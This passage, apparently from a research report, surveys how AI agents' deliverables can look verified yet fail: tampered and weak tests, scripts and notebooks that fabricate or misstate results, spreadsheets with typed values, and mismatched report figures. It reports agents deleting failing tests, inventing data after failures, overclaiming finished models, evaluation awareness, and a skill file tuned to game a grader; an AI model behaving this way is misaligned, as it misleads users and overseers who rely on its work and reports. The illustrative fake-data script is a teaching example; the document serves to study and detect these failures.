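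Models may also behave differently when they suspect a test. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) cites a figure from the Mythos 5.2 card. In 43% of the transcripts from Anthropic's automated behavioural audit, a judge with access to the model's internal states concluded that awareness of being tested had shaped a choice. The figure for Opus 5.5 was 36%. As cheema complains, Anthropic gives little idea of whether the awareness makes the behaviour look better or worse. The audit is separate from the impossible tasks, but tests that flatly contradict the request could well arouse the same suspicion.

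There is little evidence from outside such tests. Zhong and colleagues cite a developer who complained online that Claude "just casually deleted my test file". Anthropic reviewed several hundred thousand transcripts from Mythos Preview's training and saw it, like earlier models, delete failing tests instead of fixing the underlying problem, but gave no rate. Anthropic also monitored the model's use inside the company and reported rates for several kinds of misbehaviour, but not for test tampering.

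ImpossibleBench also provides the best evidence that agents cheat on solvable tasks. The researchers ran their LLM judges over passing runs on the original benchmarks and read some of the flagged runs. In most of the runs they read, the agent had cheated by editing tests or special-casing. They did not check every run, so this shows that agents cheat on ordinary tasks but not how often.

### Mutation testing

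Mutation testing is a long-established way to find out whether tests can fail. Programmers plant small bugs in a correct program, one at a time, and run the tests against each faulty copy, called a mutant. The mutation score is the share of mutants that make at least one test fail. Ma and colleagues in effect created a single mutant when they replaced the column-resizing method with one that did nothing.

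Take the correct parcel function and the shop's three tests (1 kg costs 5, 3 kg costs 9, 1 kg express costs 10), and plant five bugs:

| Planted bug | Do the three tests catch it? |
|---|---|
| Each further kilogram costs 3 euros, not 2 | Yes: 3 kg costs 11 |
| The first kilogram counts as a further one too | Yes: 1 kg costs 7 |
| Express triples the price | Yes: 1 kg express costs 15 |
| Express always costs 10, whatever the weight | No |
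| The price stops rising above 10 kg | No |

The score is 3 out of 5, or 60%. Adding a test that a 3 kg express parcel costs 18 catches the express bug and raises the score to 4 out of 5, or 80%. Adding the weakened version, which only requires a price above zero, leaves the score at 60%. The shop has four passing tests in both cases, so it can't tell from the number of tests which version it has.

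### TestSuiteBench

*TestSuiteBench* (Egashira, Mündler-Sasahara et al., 2026) uses mutation testing to measure the tests that agents write. It contains 165 open-source command-line programs, each with a detailed written specification. The agent receives only the specification and has to write a complete set of tests. The benchmark then runs those tests on the real program and on an average of 74 mutants, which are versions of the program that each break one requirement. It ignores any test that fails on the real program, since that test would appear to catch every mutant. The reference tests catch every mutant, so a score of 100% is possible.

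As a comparison, the researchers had the same models write the programs themselves from the same specifications.

| Model | Agent's tests that pass on the real program | Planted bugs caught | Reference tests that the agent's own program passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.1% | 55.5% | 91.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 94.3% | 50.1% | 92.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 88.2% | 37.9% | 86.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 94.4% | 37.7% | 86.9% |
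| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 78.1% | 28.6% | 66.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 74.1% | 19.3% | 65.4% |

Almost all of Opus 5's tests were correct, yet together they missed nearly half of the planted bugs. The high figures in the first column are weak evidence that the tests are useful, because a test that asserts nothing would also pass on the real program. The high figures in the last column rule out misunderstood specifications as the reason for the missed bugs. When Sol could also experiment with the working program, its share of correct tests rose to 98.4%, but its mutation score rose only from 37.7% to 38.1%.

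Many mutants went uncaught because the suites had no test for the changed behavior. Sol's test suites were about a fifth of the size of the reference suites. In a program that searches code for patterns and accepts several files at once, one mutant ignored every file after the first. Opus caught it by testing with two files, but Sol tested with only one and missed it. Combining suites from different models added little. Together, the suites from Opus, Sol and Gemini caught 59% of all mutants, compared with 54% for Opus alone.

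Other misses came from checks as loose as the parcel test that accepts any price above zero. One program can generate completion scripts, which let a command-line shell finish half-typed commands. When asked for a script for the shell Elvish, a mutant produced one for another shell, Zsh. Opus's test requested an Elvish script but checked only that the result was long and mentioned some commands, so the Zsh script passed. A developer scanning the test names would have thought that Elvish was covered.

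These scores don't mean that agents' tests miss half of real bugs. The researchers designed the mutants to be hard to catch, and 73% of them fail exactly one test in a reference suite that typically has several hundred. Real bugs often break more than one thing. But the specifications are also far more detailed than most developers get. When the projects' own documentation replaced the specifications for a sample of 30 programs, Sol's score fell from 25.5% to 4.0%.

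In TestSuiteBench, the agent also has no code to restate in its tests, because it works only from a specification. In everyday use, an agent often writes the tests just after the program and can copy the program's mistakes into them. In 33 of the 165 tasks, Opus's transcripts show signs that it planted bugs, without being prompted, to check whether its tests would catch them.

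## Scripts and notebooks that do not produce the results they show

Some scripts that accompany a deliverable print the reported numbers without computing them from the data. A reader who runs one and sees the expected number may wrongly take it as evidence for the result. Other scripts may have computed the number once, on the agent's machine, but fail everywhere else.

### Code that runs without doing the analysis

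Suppose a shop asks an agent whether promotions increase its daily sales. The agent delivers this (invented) script:

```python
import numpy as np
import pandas as pd

def load_sales():
    try:
        return pd.read_csv("store_sales.csv")
    except Exception:
        rng = np.random.default_rng(42)
        promo = np.repeat([0, 1], 500)
        sales = rng.normal(200 + 16 * promo, 30)
        return pd.DataFrame({"promo": promo, "sales": sales})

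def remove_outliers(df):
    return df[df["sales"] < df["sales"].quantile(0.99)]

df = load_sales()
means = df.groupby("promo")["sales"].mean()
print(f"Days analysed: {len(df)}")
print(f"Sales uplift from promotions: {means[1] / means[0] - 1:.1%}")
print("Forecast accuracy: 91.3%")
```

If the sales file is missing, Python runs the `except` block, which makes up 1,000 days of sales. The line `sales = rng.normal(200 + 16 * promo, 30)` draws random figures that average about 200 euros on ordinary days and 216 euros on promotion days, so the script reports an uplift of roughly 8% without using any real sales data.

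The 42 is a seed, a starting number that makes the random number generator produce the same sequence on every run. A manager who runs the script twice will get the same uplift both times and may take that as confirmation of the result.

The last line prints an accuracy for a forecast that the script never makes. The script also never calls `remove_outliers`. If the agent's summary mentions removing outliers, a reader who searches the code will find a sensible function for it and may not notice that it has no effect on the result.

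Programmers often test an analysis on made-up data before the real data arrives, which is legitimate, but this script switches to made-up data silently. Without the `except` block, it would have stopped with an error naming the missing file, and the manager would have known what to send.

An error handler can also substitute a default value, such as a zero or an empty list. Kuznetsov, Pantiukhin and colleagues (2026), in *From FAIR to AWARE*, describe a climate-information system in which a software change broke the literature search. The system reported each crash as "no relevant documents found" and answered without the literature. The researchers discovered the problem only when they reviewed the logs and found 28 identical errors.

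### Invented data in real projects

Kuznetsov and colleagues build agents that search climate archives and analyse the data. They catalogued 28 incidents from four of their own systems. In one type of incident, a download failed and the agent filled variables named as if they held climate-model output with random numbers. In another case, the agent tried every route to an archive, the last of which ended at a payment page that only a person could get past, and then invented the data it couldn't download. Someone noticed this when reading the final response.

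The researchers now run a checker on the agent's code before it executes. The checker blocks code that substitutes random numbers for model output, and it has already done so in some cases. The researchers warn against inferring incident rates from their catalogue because it includes only the incidents they happened to notice.

*GenoMAS* (2025), which presents a system for analysing gene-expression data, includes a similar case from medicine. An agent working on an atherosclerosis dataset could not read the patients' clinical details, so it labelled a random 40% of the samples as diseased and gave every patient a random age between 40 and 80. It then joined these invented values to the real gene measurements, so any link between a gene and the disease in the resulting table was noise.

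The table passed an automatic check of its label distribution because a 40/60 split is plausible, and the system saved it as usable. The agent had written in a note that the clinical data was synthetic and "for testing purposes only", but someone who received only the table would not have known to discard it.

*How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026), a study of agents on 100 research tasks, describes an agent that invented inputs for a meta-analysis, which pools the results of published trials. The agent's web tool reported that it could not read one trial's figures, which were in tables stored as images, and that it would not estimate them. The agent then filled in the missing averages in its own script, using an assumed baseline and partial descriptions from the text. It reported a significant negative effect at the 15% dose, with a p-value of 0.047. The agent applied a standard formula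 properly, so a reader who checked only the statistics would have found nothing wrong.

The example is borderline, as the paper acknowledges, because some inputs were genuine and the agent's code comments described the step as reconstruction. The paper also calls invented results of this kind rare, which helps balance the most quoted figure on the subject.

### MLR-Bench

*MLR-Bench* (Chen, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) collected 201 open-ended research tasks from machine-learning workshops and had language models propose ideas, run experiments and write papers. Experiments took much more effort to evaluate, so they were run for only ten tasks, using Claude Code with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In eight of the ten, the reported results came from synthetic or placeholder data.

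With a sample of ten, that agent's true rate could be anywhere from under half to nearly 100%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet is also several generations old, so the 80% describes an agent from early 2025.

In the logs, the invented results typically followed a failure, such as a runtime error or a software package that would not install. Instead of reporting the failure, the agent generated simulated results and carried on, even when instructed not to fabricate anything. Chen and colleagues suspect that the agent had learned to favour output that looks complete.

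Human reviewers, who mostly read the papers, caught some of the invented results because the numbers were implausible. One reviewer pointed out that random sampling should score close to 0.5 on one test, but the paper reported 0.65. An LLM judge that could also see the code and logs caught more. Kuznetsov and colleagues cite a separate experiment in which a language model detected planted flaws in research with 55% accuracy from the paper alone and 82% with the code and logs as well.

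Chen and colleagues also compared their system with AI Scientist-v2, another automated research system, on the same ten tasks. LLM judges looked for fabrications, and people verified the judges' findings. For both systems, more than half of the tasks led to papers with faked results. More than half also led to papers describing methods that the code did not implement, such as a paper that claims to use reinforcement learning when the code contains none.

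### Code that nobody else can run

A clean re-run tests whether a script works for someone else by running it from the start on a fresh machine, with only what the agent delivered. Many scripts fail at the first line that opens a file. A script that reads `/home/agent/workspace/orders.csv` works on the agent's machine, but that machine is often temporary and disappears when the session ends. Others fail because they need a package that the agent installed while working but did not list.

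A notebook is a document made of cells of code, with each cell's output saved below it. The user or agent can run the cells in any order, and the program keeps every variable in memory until someone restarts it. The saved output may therefore depend on code that is no longer in the document.

Suppose an agent wants the average value of a shop's orders, and one of the four orders is a 950-euro test that should not count. (This example is also invented.) It runs these cells:

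```python
# Cell 1
orders = [40, 50, 60, 950]

# Cell 2
sum(orders) / len(orders)      # output: 275.0

# Cell 3
orders.remove(950)
```

The agent then runs the second cell again, which now gives 50.0, and tidies up by deleting the third. The notebook it delivers has two cells:

```python
# In [1]
orders = [40, 50, 60, 950]

# In [4]
sum(orders) / len(orders)      # saved output: 50.0
```

The notebook shows an average of 50 euros under code that cannot produce it. Restarting the notebook and running it from the top gives 275 euros. The correct average is 50, because the 950-euro order was a test, but the notebook no longer contains the step that excluded that order.

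The numbers in square brackets beside a notebook's cells show the order in which the cells ran. A jump from 1 to 4 means that the cells numbered 2 and 3 have since been re-run or deleted. Gaps like this are common and usually harmless, because people often re-run cells while fixing mistakes. A gap only means that the saved output needs to be checked with a clean re-run. An unbroken sequence doesn't prove much either. A notebook file stores outputs as text next to the code, so an agent that writes the file directly can include an output that no cell produced.

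If the deleted cell had created a variable instead of changing one, the clean re-run would have stopped with an error. That would have been better, because nobody could mistake the notebook for a working one.

### How often agents' projects run on a fresh machine

In *AI-Generated Code Is Not Reproducible (Yet)*, Vangala, Adibifar and colleagues (2025) asked three coding agents to write 100 small projects each and to include everything needed to run the code on a clean machine. Of the 300 projects, 205 (68.3%) ran as delivered. The rate was 89.2% for Python, 61.9% for JavaScript and 44.0% for Java.

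The paper's title attributes the failures to gaps in the lists of packages, but a missing package caused only 10 of the 95. Fifty were ordinary bugs, including wrong assumptions about where files were. Another 16 projects were too malformed to attempt. Fourteen of the 95 did run but needed an outside service, such as a database, to work fully. Fixing a failed project took about 15 minutes on average.

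Two of the researchers, Vangala and Malik, ran a larger follow-up study, *Code That Works, Environments That Don't* (2026). They gave Claude Code, Codex and Gemini Code Assist 50 tasks each in four languages, for a total of 600 projects. They ran each project in a container, an isolated environment with only that language's tools installed. When a project failed, they pasted the error message back to the agent and let it try again, up to ten times.

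On the first attempt, Claude Code's projects ran 96% of the time in JavaScript, 86% in Python, 36% in C++ and 18% in Java. Gemini's ran 80% of the time in C++ but only 32% in Python. After repairs, Claude Code reached 100% in all four languages, and the lowest rate for any agent and language was 94%. Most repairs took one to three rounds.

Of Claude Code's 32 failed first attempts in C++, 28 failed because the code assumed the machine had a system library that was missing, such as the encryption library OpenSSL. A developer's own computer often has these libraries already, so the same code could work there and fail on a customer's server. Once Claude Code saw the error, it fixed all 28. So the agents can mostly write code that runs on other machines, if someone tests it there and tells them the result.

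Success rates depend heavily on the set-up. In the 2025 study, Claude Code succeeded on 80% of the Java projects and Gemini on all of the Python ones. In the study a year later, those rates were 18% and 32% respectively. The tasks, containers and instructions had all changed, and the agents surely did not get that much worse at programming. Either study alone would give a misleading impression of which agent to trust with which language.

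A project can also run only because some other package happens to install one that the agent's code needs but the agent did not list. In one machine-learning project from the 2025 study, the agent listed three packages, but the code loaded 52 when it ran. Most of these were dependencies of the listed packages. One was `numpy`, which the agent's own code used directly but the agent had not listed.

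An agent may list a package that does not exist. Normally the installation fails, but if an attacker has registered the invented name, a reader who follows the agent's instructions will install the attacker's code. Vangala and Malik mention earlier research that links invented package names to attacks on software supply chains, though they give no rate.

Notebooks written by people often fail to reproduce their results too. In 2019, João Pimentel and colleagues published an attempt to re-run more than 860,000 notebooks from the code-sharing site GitHub. About 24% ran without an error, and about 4% gave the same results as the saved ones. This does not show that agents are better than people at writing code that others can run. Most of the people who put those notebooks on GitHub had not promised that they would work for anyone else, whereas Vangala and colleagues explicitly asked agents for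 code that would, and tested it when it was new. Neither study of agents covered notebooks, and both counted a project as a success if it ran without an error. Their results are therefore comparable to the 24% figure for people, and they have no equivalent of the 4%.

### What automated research systems release

A reader who reruns research code wants to see the same result, not just a run without errors. Machine-learning experiments usually involve random choices, so a second run gives a slightly different number unless it uses the same seeds. Without the seeds, a reader may be unable to tell whether a small difference is due to chance or the reported figure never came from this code. The reader could find out from the agent's transcript, which would show the original run.

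*Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni et al., 2026) surveys what the developers of 24 such systems publish. Developers released code for 20 of the systems (83%), but seeds or execution traces for only nine (38%). For 16, they explained how they chose which results to report, which matters when a system makes many attempts and shows the best one.

Counting published files is fairly objective. When a second person independently classified ten of the systems, the two classifiers agreed 90% of the time on what the developers had released. But Ding and colleagues did not try to run any of the repositories, so the 83% is an upper limit on the share of systems a reader could run from the published code.

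### The ReAgent audit

In *Beyond the Text*, Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026) examined 188 repositories from AutoSOTA, an automated research system that aims for record results in machine learning, and tried to run the code. Each repository should contain the code, the experimental results and a report written by an agent. The researchers checked whether the code supported the report, and built an auditing tool, ReAgent, to do this automatically. The counts below come from their own manual audit, in which Claude models suggested problems and three of the researchers checked them.

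Shen and colleagues had to set aside 92 of the 188 repositories as unverifiable before they could begin. Three had no report, 10 had no code, and 79 relied on an unavailable dataset or checkpoint (a file containing a trained model). "Unverifiable" seems the right label, since the results might be sound, but a reader who received one of these repositories would have had no way to find out.

Of the 96 repositories they could audit, 28 had at least one mismatch between the report and the code:

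| Problem found by reading the code | Number of cases |
|---|---|
| The method works differently from the description | 10 |
| Test answers leaked into training or tuning | 7 |
| Reported settings differ from those in the code | 4 |
| A described method is missing | 4 |
| A module exists but does nothing or never runs | 1 |
| Results typed into the code | 1 |
| Synthetic or reduced data in place of the stated dataset | 0 |
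| Other problems, such as unlisted packages | 6 |

The last row contains gaps in the documentation more than contradictions. The rows above it total only 27, so at least one of the 28 repositories is included only because of such a gap.

Crude fabrication was almost absent from the audited AutoSOTA repositories. One had hard-coded results and none had made-up data, whereas Chen and colleagues found synthetic or placeholder data behind eight of ten results. The agents had improved in the meantime, which may explain part of the difference. The tasks also differed, because at least some of the AutoSOTA repositories use the official evaluation code of an existing method, so those agents started from working code. The audit also left out the 79 repositories with missing data or checkpoints. Agents in the earlier cases invented data when they could not get real data, so if AutoSOTA's agents did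 the same, the evidence is most likely to be in those 79.

The researchers had agents try to re-run the experiments in isolated environments, inspected the logs, and repeated some of the failures by hand. Of the 96 repositories, 33 reproduced their reported figures. The other 63 include some whose runs were blocked, so they are not necessarily all wrong.

One of the blocked runs was for a repository that reported an image-quality score of 32.24. The re-run scored 30.66, but it could not use the full pipeline because the file that should have held the trained model was a web page saved under the model's file name. The lower score is therefore weak evidence that the reported score was exaggerated. A reader who checked only the list of files would have seen a checkpoint with the right name in the right folder.

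### Running the code and reading it

Of the 33 repositories that reproduced their figures, 8 (24%) had code that did not match the report, compared with 20 of the 63 (32%) that did not reproduce theirs. Reproducing the reported figures was therefore only weak evidence that the code did what the report described.

In one repository, the agent reported that a technique had reduced the error on a standard benchmark from 0.1829 to 0.1539. The evaluation code ran, but it used a different technique. Anyone applying the result to another problem would have copied the wrong method. Leaked test answers are worse in this respect, because they raise the score every time the code runs.

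A re-run and a reading of the code miss different things:

| Fault | Clean re-run | Reading the code |
|---|---|---|
| Figure typed into the script | Prints the same figure again | Finds it |
| Random data with a fixed seed | Prints the same figure again | Finds it |
| Method differs from the report | Can still give the reported figure | Finds it if the reader compares the two |
| Missing data, package or checkpoint | Fails visibly, unless an error handler hides it | Easy to miss |
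| Notebook output that depends on a deleted cell | Gives an error or a different result | Finds a gap in the cell numbers at most |
| Figure from an earlier version of the code | Gives a different result | Usually misses it |

Someone reading the shop's script would find the random sales within a minute. Someone who only ran it could find them by editing the sales file, if they had one, and checking whether the uplift changed. Neither check is enough if the code produces a genuine figure and the report attaches it to the wrong experiment.

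Whether reading the code reveals an error also depends on what the reader knows. Kuznetsov and colleagues point out that re-running a pipeline reproduces its bugs. They describe an agent that calculated the water balance of large river basins but left out a weighting for how much of each grid cell is land. No error appeared, and the chart was within a few per cent of the correct one. A re-run would have drawn the same chart, and a reader of the code would have had to know that the weighting was needed to notice it was missing.

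ReAgent automates both kinds of check by comparing the report's claims with the code, then running the experiments and recording the output. Its reading stage found 23 of the 28 repositories with mismatches, including seven of the eight that had reproduced their figures. It also raised false alarms on 16 sound repositories, a number calculated from the published accuracy. Codex, given the same material and the same underlying model, found 19 of the 28 and raised 47 false alarms.

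A general-purpose agent can also make mistakes when it runs the code. In one case, Codex took a shortcut to save computing time and concluded that an improvement from 99.31 to 99.42 could not be verified. ReAgent ran the official evaluation and got 99.42.

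## Spreadsheets with values where formulas should be

A workbook should be easier to check than a script if its totals are formulas, because a reader can click on a total and see how the program calculated it. In the invented customer workbook, clicking would have shown only the typed 18.4%.

### Formulas, stored results and typed values

A cell can contain a formula, such as `=SUM(B2:B4)`, or a typed value, such as 450. Excel saves each formula's result in the file alongside the formula, so a file preview or another program can show the number without calculating anything. A reader who sees 450 on the screen therefore can't tell whether Excel just calculated it, whether it is left over from an earlier calculation, or whether somebody typed it.

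Suppose a shop's sales were 100 in January, 150 in February and 200 in March, and an agent puts the total below them. (This example is invented.) The shop then discovers that January's figure should have been 120:

| What the total cell contains | Total at delivery | Total after the correction |
|---|---|---|
| `=SUM(B2:B4)` | 450 | 470 |
| 450, typed by the agent | 450 | 450 |

The typed total was right when the agent delivered it. It is now 20 too low, and the workbook gives no warning.

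Some numbers, such as the monthly sales, should be typed because they are inputs that no formula in the workbook could produce. Financial modellers label these inputs, keep them together and usually colour them blue, with formulas in black. A typed result in black is especially misleading because black indicates a formula.

A constant can also sit inside a formula. Suppose the shop's workbook has a tax rate of 20% in cell B6, but the agent calculates the tax as `=B5*0.2` instead of `=B5*B6`. Both formulas give 90 on sales of 450, and both rise to 94 when January is corrected. But if the shop changes the rate in B6 to 25%, the first formula still uses 20%. This error is harder to spot than a typed total because the cell contains a formula, and its result updates when any input except the rate changes.

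### How typed values get into the file

Many agents edit spreadsheets by writing Python code. An agent can add up sales figures in Python and write the total, 450, into a cell. It could write a formula instead, but openpyxl, a common Python library for Excel files, saves the formula without calculating its result. Excel normally calculates the result when someone opens the file, but a program that only reads stored results will find the cell empty.

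The agent can avoid this by opening and re-saving the file in a program that calculates formulas, such as the free office suite LibreOffice. For *MBABench*, a benchmark in which agents build financial workbooks, Yen, Poeltl and colleagues (2026) wrote agent software that makes LibreOffice recalculate after every edit. Across more than 1,850 attempts, no finished workbook contained a formula error such as a division by zero. But recalculation was slow on large workbooks, and it sometimes ran past a 90-second limit and corrupted formulas.

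Some formulas also fail in the agent's environment. Financial models often contain deliberate circular references, where interest depends on debt, debt on cash flow, and cash flow on interest. Excel can solve these by repeating the calculation until the numbers settle. In one MBABench task, Claude's web version relied on LibreOffice, which did not do this in that set-up, and 1,044 of its 1,782 formulas returned errors. Claude then began rebuilding the model to do the calculation in Python, but the session ended before it finished.

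These technical problems explain only some of the typed values. Claude for Excel and ChatGPT for Excel often typed values even though they work inside Excel, which calculates a formula as soon as it is entered. GPT-5.4 typed 24.7% of its answer-sheet cells as plain numbers in the researchers' own software, where LibreOffice recalculated after every edit.

### MBABench

The MBABench tasks come mostly from financial modelling competitions and a training course for bankers. A typical task is to model a company's profits, debts and cash over ten years and work out whether buying it would be profitable. Yen and colleagues tested more than 18 agents. An LLM judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, compared each workbook with a reference solution and marked it pass or fail on each of a list of criteria for accuracy, formulas and formatting. Hard-coding is one of the formula criteria, so a workbook with all the right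 answers can still lose marks if the agent typed them in instead of using formulas.

The judge's verdicts matched those of human experts in 92% of 408 cases. On the hard-coding criterion, they matched in 21 of 24. The judge also detected all five hard-coded values that the researchers planted in correct workbooks.

Experts who inspected the workbooks found that Claude for Excel, ChatGPT for Excel and ChatGPT Pro tended to type values where formulas belonged. The two Excel products did this especially on harder tasks. In the most extreme case, Claude for Excel entered an entire company model as typed values. The cell for 2019 revenue, for example, contained a number instead of a formula multiplying orders by price. Claude for Excel also typed a cost ratio of 0.26 into a formula instead of referring to the assumptions table. Claude's web version generally built better workbooks, but in a trading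 simulation of more than 1,000 rows it filled the output columns with numbers calculated elsewhere.

Yen and colleagues report that the typed values were usually correct, so comparing them with an answer key would rarely have found a problem. But a reader can't tell from the workbook which typed numbers are correct. A manager who wanted to check the typed company model would have to rebuild it, which is the job the manager had delegated. The manager also couldn't use it to see what would happen if orders fell by 10%.

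The finding about the three products comes from experts reading workbooks, and the paper does not report a rate for each product. Some of these agents ran on GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, and OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger models.

A live formula can be wrong and still show the right number. In another MBABench task, Claude's web version had to add up the previous four quarters, but its formula was off by one quarter. The quarterly figures were so close together that the answer matched the reference anyway. A reader could have found the mistake by clicking on the cell.

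### Two newer benchmarks that treat typed answers differently

Poeltl, Yen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AI Agents on Constructing Financial Spreadsheets Beyond Simple Verifiability*, present MBABench-2.0, a follow-up with 101 new tasks. They estimate that the longest task would take an experienced modeller 33 hours. Each agent receives house standards like those a firm gives its analysts, and the researchers grade its workbook on up to 126 criteria.

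An agent fails the most heavily weighted criterion if any final answer is wrong, missing or typed in instead of calculated with a formula. Even a correct typed number fails, because nobody can verify whether the workbook produced it or the agent copied it from another program. Only text answers such as "Yes" may be typed. Other criteria forbid constants inside formulas, apart from fixed ones such as 12 months in a year, and require summary pages to update when an input changes.

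The best agent, Codex with GPT-6 Astra, passed 16% of the tasks. A workbook passes if every answer is right and it breaks only a few of the other rules. On tasks of medium difficulty or above, no agent got all the answers right more than 59% of the time.

Typing in values instead of formulas was apparently not a main reason for these failures. Poeltl and colleagues attribute 44% of the failures on final answers to misread instructions and 28% to poor professional judgement, and none of their five categories covers correct numbers typed in place of formulas. The agents may have improved, or the house standards may have helped.

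Hard-coding was still a problem in other parts of the workbooks. One task asks for a daily model of a company over ten years and includes 130 questions about the results. Only Claude Fable 5.1, working in Anthropic's Cowork product, answered all 130 correctly. It still failed the task because it had hard-coded the dates and the ten-year horizon, and its company model broke when key inputs changed substantially. Eleven of the 14 agents that ran in commercial products or coding tools hard-coded the timeline in a similar way.

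*SpreadsheetBench 2* (2026) gives agents existing business workbooks to complete, repair or turn into charts. The best of eight models, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 34.9% across all 321 tasks and 12% on the repair tasks. The repair tasks contain ten types of planted error, including constants inside formulas. On those, the models' average scores for restoring the affected cells ranged from 12.2% to 39.5%.

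*SpreadsheetBench 2* compares the calculated values in the agent's workbook with those in a reference, except for charts, so a correct number typed into a cell should earn the same credit as a working formula. The same cell would fail an MBABench-2.0 task, so an agent's score on one benchmark is a poor guide to whether its workbooks would pass the other.

### Instructions that came to favour typed values

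Developers often give agents a "skill", a file of instructions that the agent loads for a certain kind of task. *SkillSpec* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that rewrites these files automatically. After each round of practice, Claude Sonnet 5 proposes several new versions, and the system adopts one only if the agent solves more validation tasks with it.

One test case was a spreadsheet skill for GPT-5.4, scored on the original SpreadsheetBench, which grades the values in the cells. The first rewrite of the skill explained that openpyxl does not calculate formulas. It told the agent to treat a request for a formula as a request to "make the correct result appear in the target cell(s)", and to do the calculation in Python and write in the literal result. The score on the validation tasks rose from 33.3% to 75.0%.

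A later revision applied this rule even when a user writes "I need a formula for X", and the score rose to 77.5%. The next revision also applied it when a user asks what is wrong with a formula and names the cell where the result should go, which raised the score to 80.8%.

According to the rewritten file, the rule is needed because a reader without a spreadsheet program can't tell an uncalculated formula from a blank cell. That is true for a program that reads stored results, and typing the number makes sense in that case. But a person who asked for a formula and opened the file in Excel would find a number that never updates. The system couldn't detect this problem because it chose which version to keep by validation score alone.

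The rule about typed values does not account for the whole 42-point gain, because the same rewrite also made the agent reopen the saved file to look for blanks and apply each operation to every row the user asked about. None of the three published revisions includes an instruction to write the formula and then recalculate the file, which would have given the user a live formula and the grader a stored result.

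An agent that followed these instructions on MBABench-2.0 would fail every task with a numerical answer. A skill file containing them could also end up in ordinary use. *Skill Transfer* (Lan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers increasingly share skills between agents and providers. Someone who installs a spreadsheet skill because of its high benchmark score should search it for rules about literal values.

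### Checking a workbook

#### Recalculate

The first step is to force Excel to recalculate everything, which Ctrl+Alt+F9 does on Windows. This replaces old stored results and can reveal formulas that never worked. Some agents in MBABench-2.0 delivered files whose formulas showed errors only after recalculation. It also helps to check that the workbook is set to calculate automatically, because in manual mode a sound formula won't respond to a changed input until someone recalculates, so it can look like a typed value. Recalculation doesn't change typed numbers.

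#### Count the formulas

Excel's "Show Formulas" command displays formulas in place of their results, so a typed number in a calculated area stands out. For a large workbook, "Go To Special" can select all the typed constants at once. Inputs should be among them, but totals, forecasts and summary figures should not.

Counting formulas can quickly show that a spreadsheet doesn't calculate anything. On a hard MBABench task whose reference solution has 20,925 formulas, Grok 4.20 added none, yet reported a "complete dynamic 30-year integrated model" with invented answers. Across 206 tasks, Grok 4.20 delivered 12 workbooks with no formulas, and Kimi K2.5 delivered 39.

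A low formula count is not always a fault. For a mortgage task, the reference solution calculated each of the 180 months separately and used 8,006 formulas, while the agents used Excel's built-in payment function and needed only 49 to 305. The shorter version works for a fixed interest rate but not for one that changes over time. A high count isn't strong evidence of quality either, because GPT-6 Astra filled even small models with thousands of inactive formula rows or columns.

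#### Change a driver

A driver is an input that many results depend on, such as the number of orders or the interest rate. To run a perturbation check, the reader changes one driver, predicts roughly what should happen, and follows the change through to the summary page. In the shop's workbook, raising January's sales from 100 to 120 should add 20 to the total. The reader should change the drivers one at a time, because the formula with the buried tax rate would respond correctly to new sales figures and fail only when the rate changed.

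A large change to an input is a better test than a small one. If one quarter's figure were ten times the others, the off-by-one sum in MBABench would no longer match the correct total.

Changing a driver also tests the workbook's own error checks, which are sometimes useless. On one MBABench-2.0 task, Astra set each forecast to the average of the past five years, then added a check that the forecast lay between the lowest and highest of those years, which is true of any average. In another workbook, Grok 4.6 built an overall status cell that showed "OK" unless some check showed "FAIL", so it still showed "OK" when a check crashed and returned an error value. Poeltl and colleagues saw status cells stay at "OK" despite broken checks in dozens of workbooks from several agents. A reader can test for this by entering an invalid input, such as text in place of a sales figure, and seeing whether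 the status changes.

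## Numbers in reports that do not match the agent's own results

An agent can calculate everything correctly in a workbook or script and still copy the wrong figure into its report. A number is traceable if a reader can follow it back to the run, metric and condition the report gives for it. A misattributed number also appears in the agent's files, but it belongs to a different run, metric or condition. The 18.4% in the invented customer report was misattributed because it was the loss rate for monthly customers only.

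### How a report comes apart from its files

Suppose a shop asks an agent whether a new method forecasts daily sales better than the old one. (This example is also invented.) Chance plays a part in training, so the agent trains and tests each method three times and saves the forecasting errors:

| Method | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Mean | Standard deviation | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
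| Old | 14% | 15% | 16% | 15.0% | 1.0 | 2 minutes |
| New | 9% | 13% | 14% | 12.0% | 2.6 | 40 minutes |

The standard deviation shows how much the three runs differ. On these results, the new method has an average error of 12.0% and takes 40 minutes. The agent could instead write any of these sentences:

| Sentence in the report | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|
| "The new method has an average error of 9%." | Its best single run |
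| "The new method has an average error of 2.6%." | The standard deviation |
| "The new method takes 2 minutes." | The old method |

A manager who searched the results for any of these figures would find it.

A figure can also go out of date. For example, an agent might find a bug after writing the report, fix it and rerun everything. The new method's average error is then 13.1%, but the summary still gives 12.0%. If the new results overwrote the old file, no results file contains 12.0%, and a reader could think the agent made it up.

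A report can also misdescribe the work itself. An agent may plan to test the forecasts on 12 weeks of sales, stop after eight to save time, and then write the methods section from its plan, so the report gives the wrong number of weeks.

### Into the Unknown

Researchers need an agent's files to compare its report with the work behind it. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Into the Unknown*, published 135 scientific papers that nine agents wrote, along with the agents' files.

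Ten scientists, almost all with ties to US national laboratories, proposed follow-ups to their own papers in fields such as quantum computing, plasma physics and materials science. As far as they knew, nobody had published these follow-ups, so the agents had no finished answer to copy. The scientists also set out what a successful paper would have to achieve.

Each agent attempted all 15 problems. It received the original paper with its code and data, and the conditions for success, including a rule that every number in the new paper must trace to an entry in the logs. It had internet access and no time limit, and it could resume work up to five times.

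An LLM judge, GPT-6 Astra, then answered a list of questions about each submission. Some covered integrity, such as whether the reported numbers came from recorded outputs. Others covered whether the required files were there and whether the work met the scientists' standards. The judge graded every submission four times, and the researchers took the majority answer to each question. A paper that failed any integrity question failed overall.

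On that standard, 114 of the 135 papers failed the integrity check:

| Model | Papers that passed the integrity check (of 15) | Integrity questions passed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 | 97.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 88.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4 | 90.4% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 66.5% |
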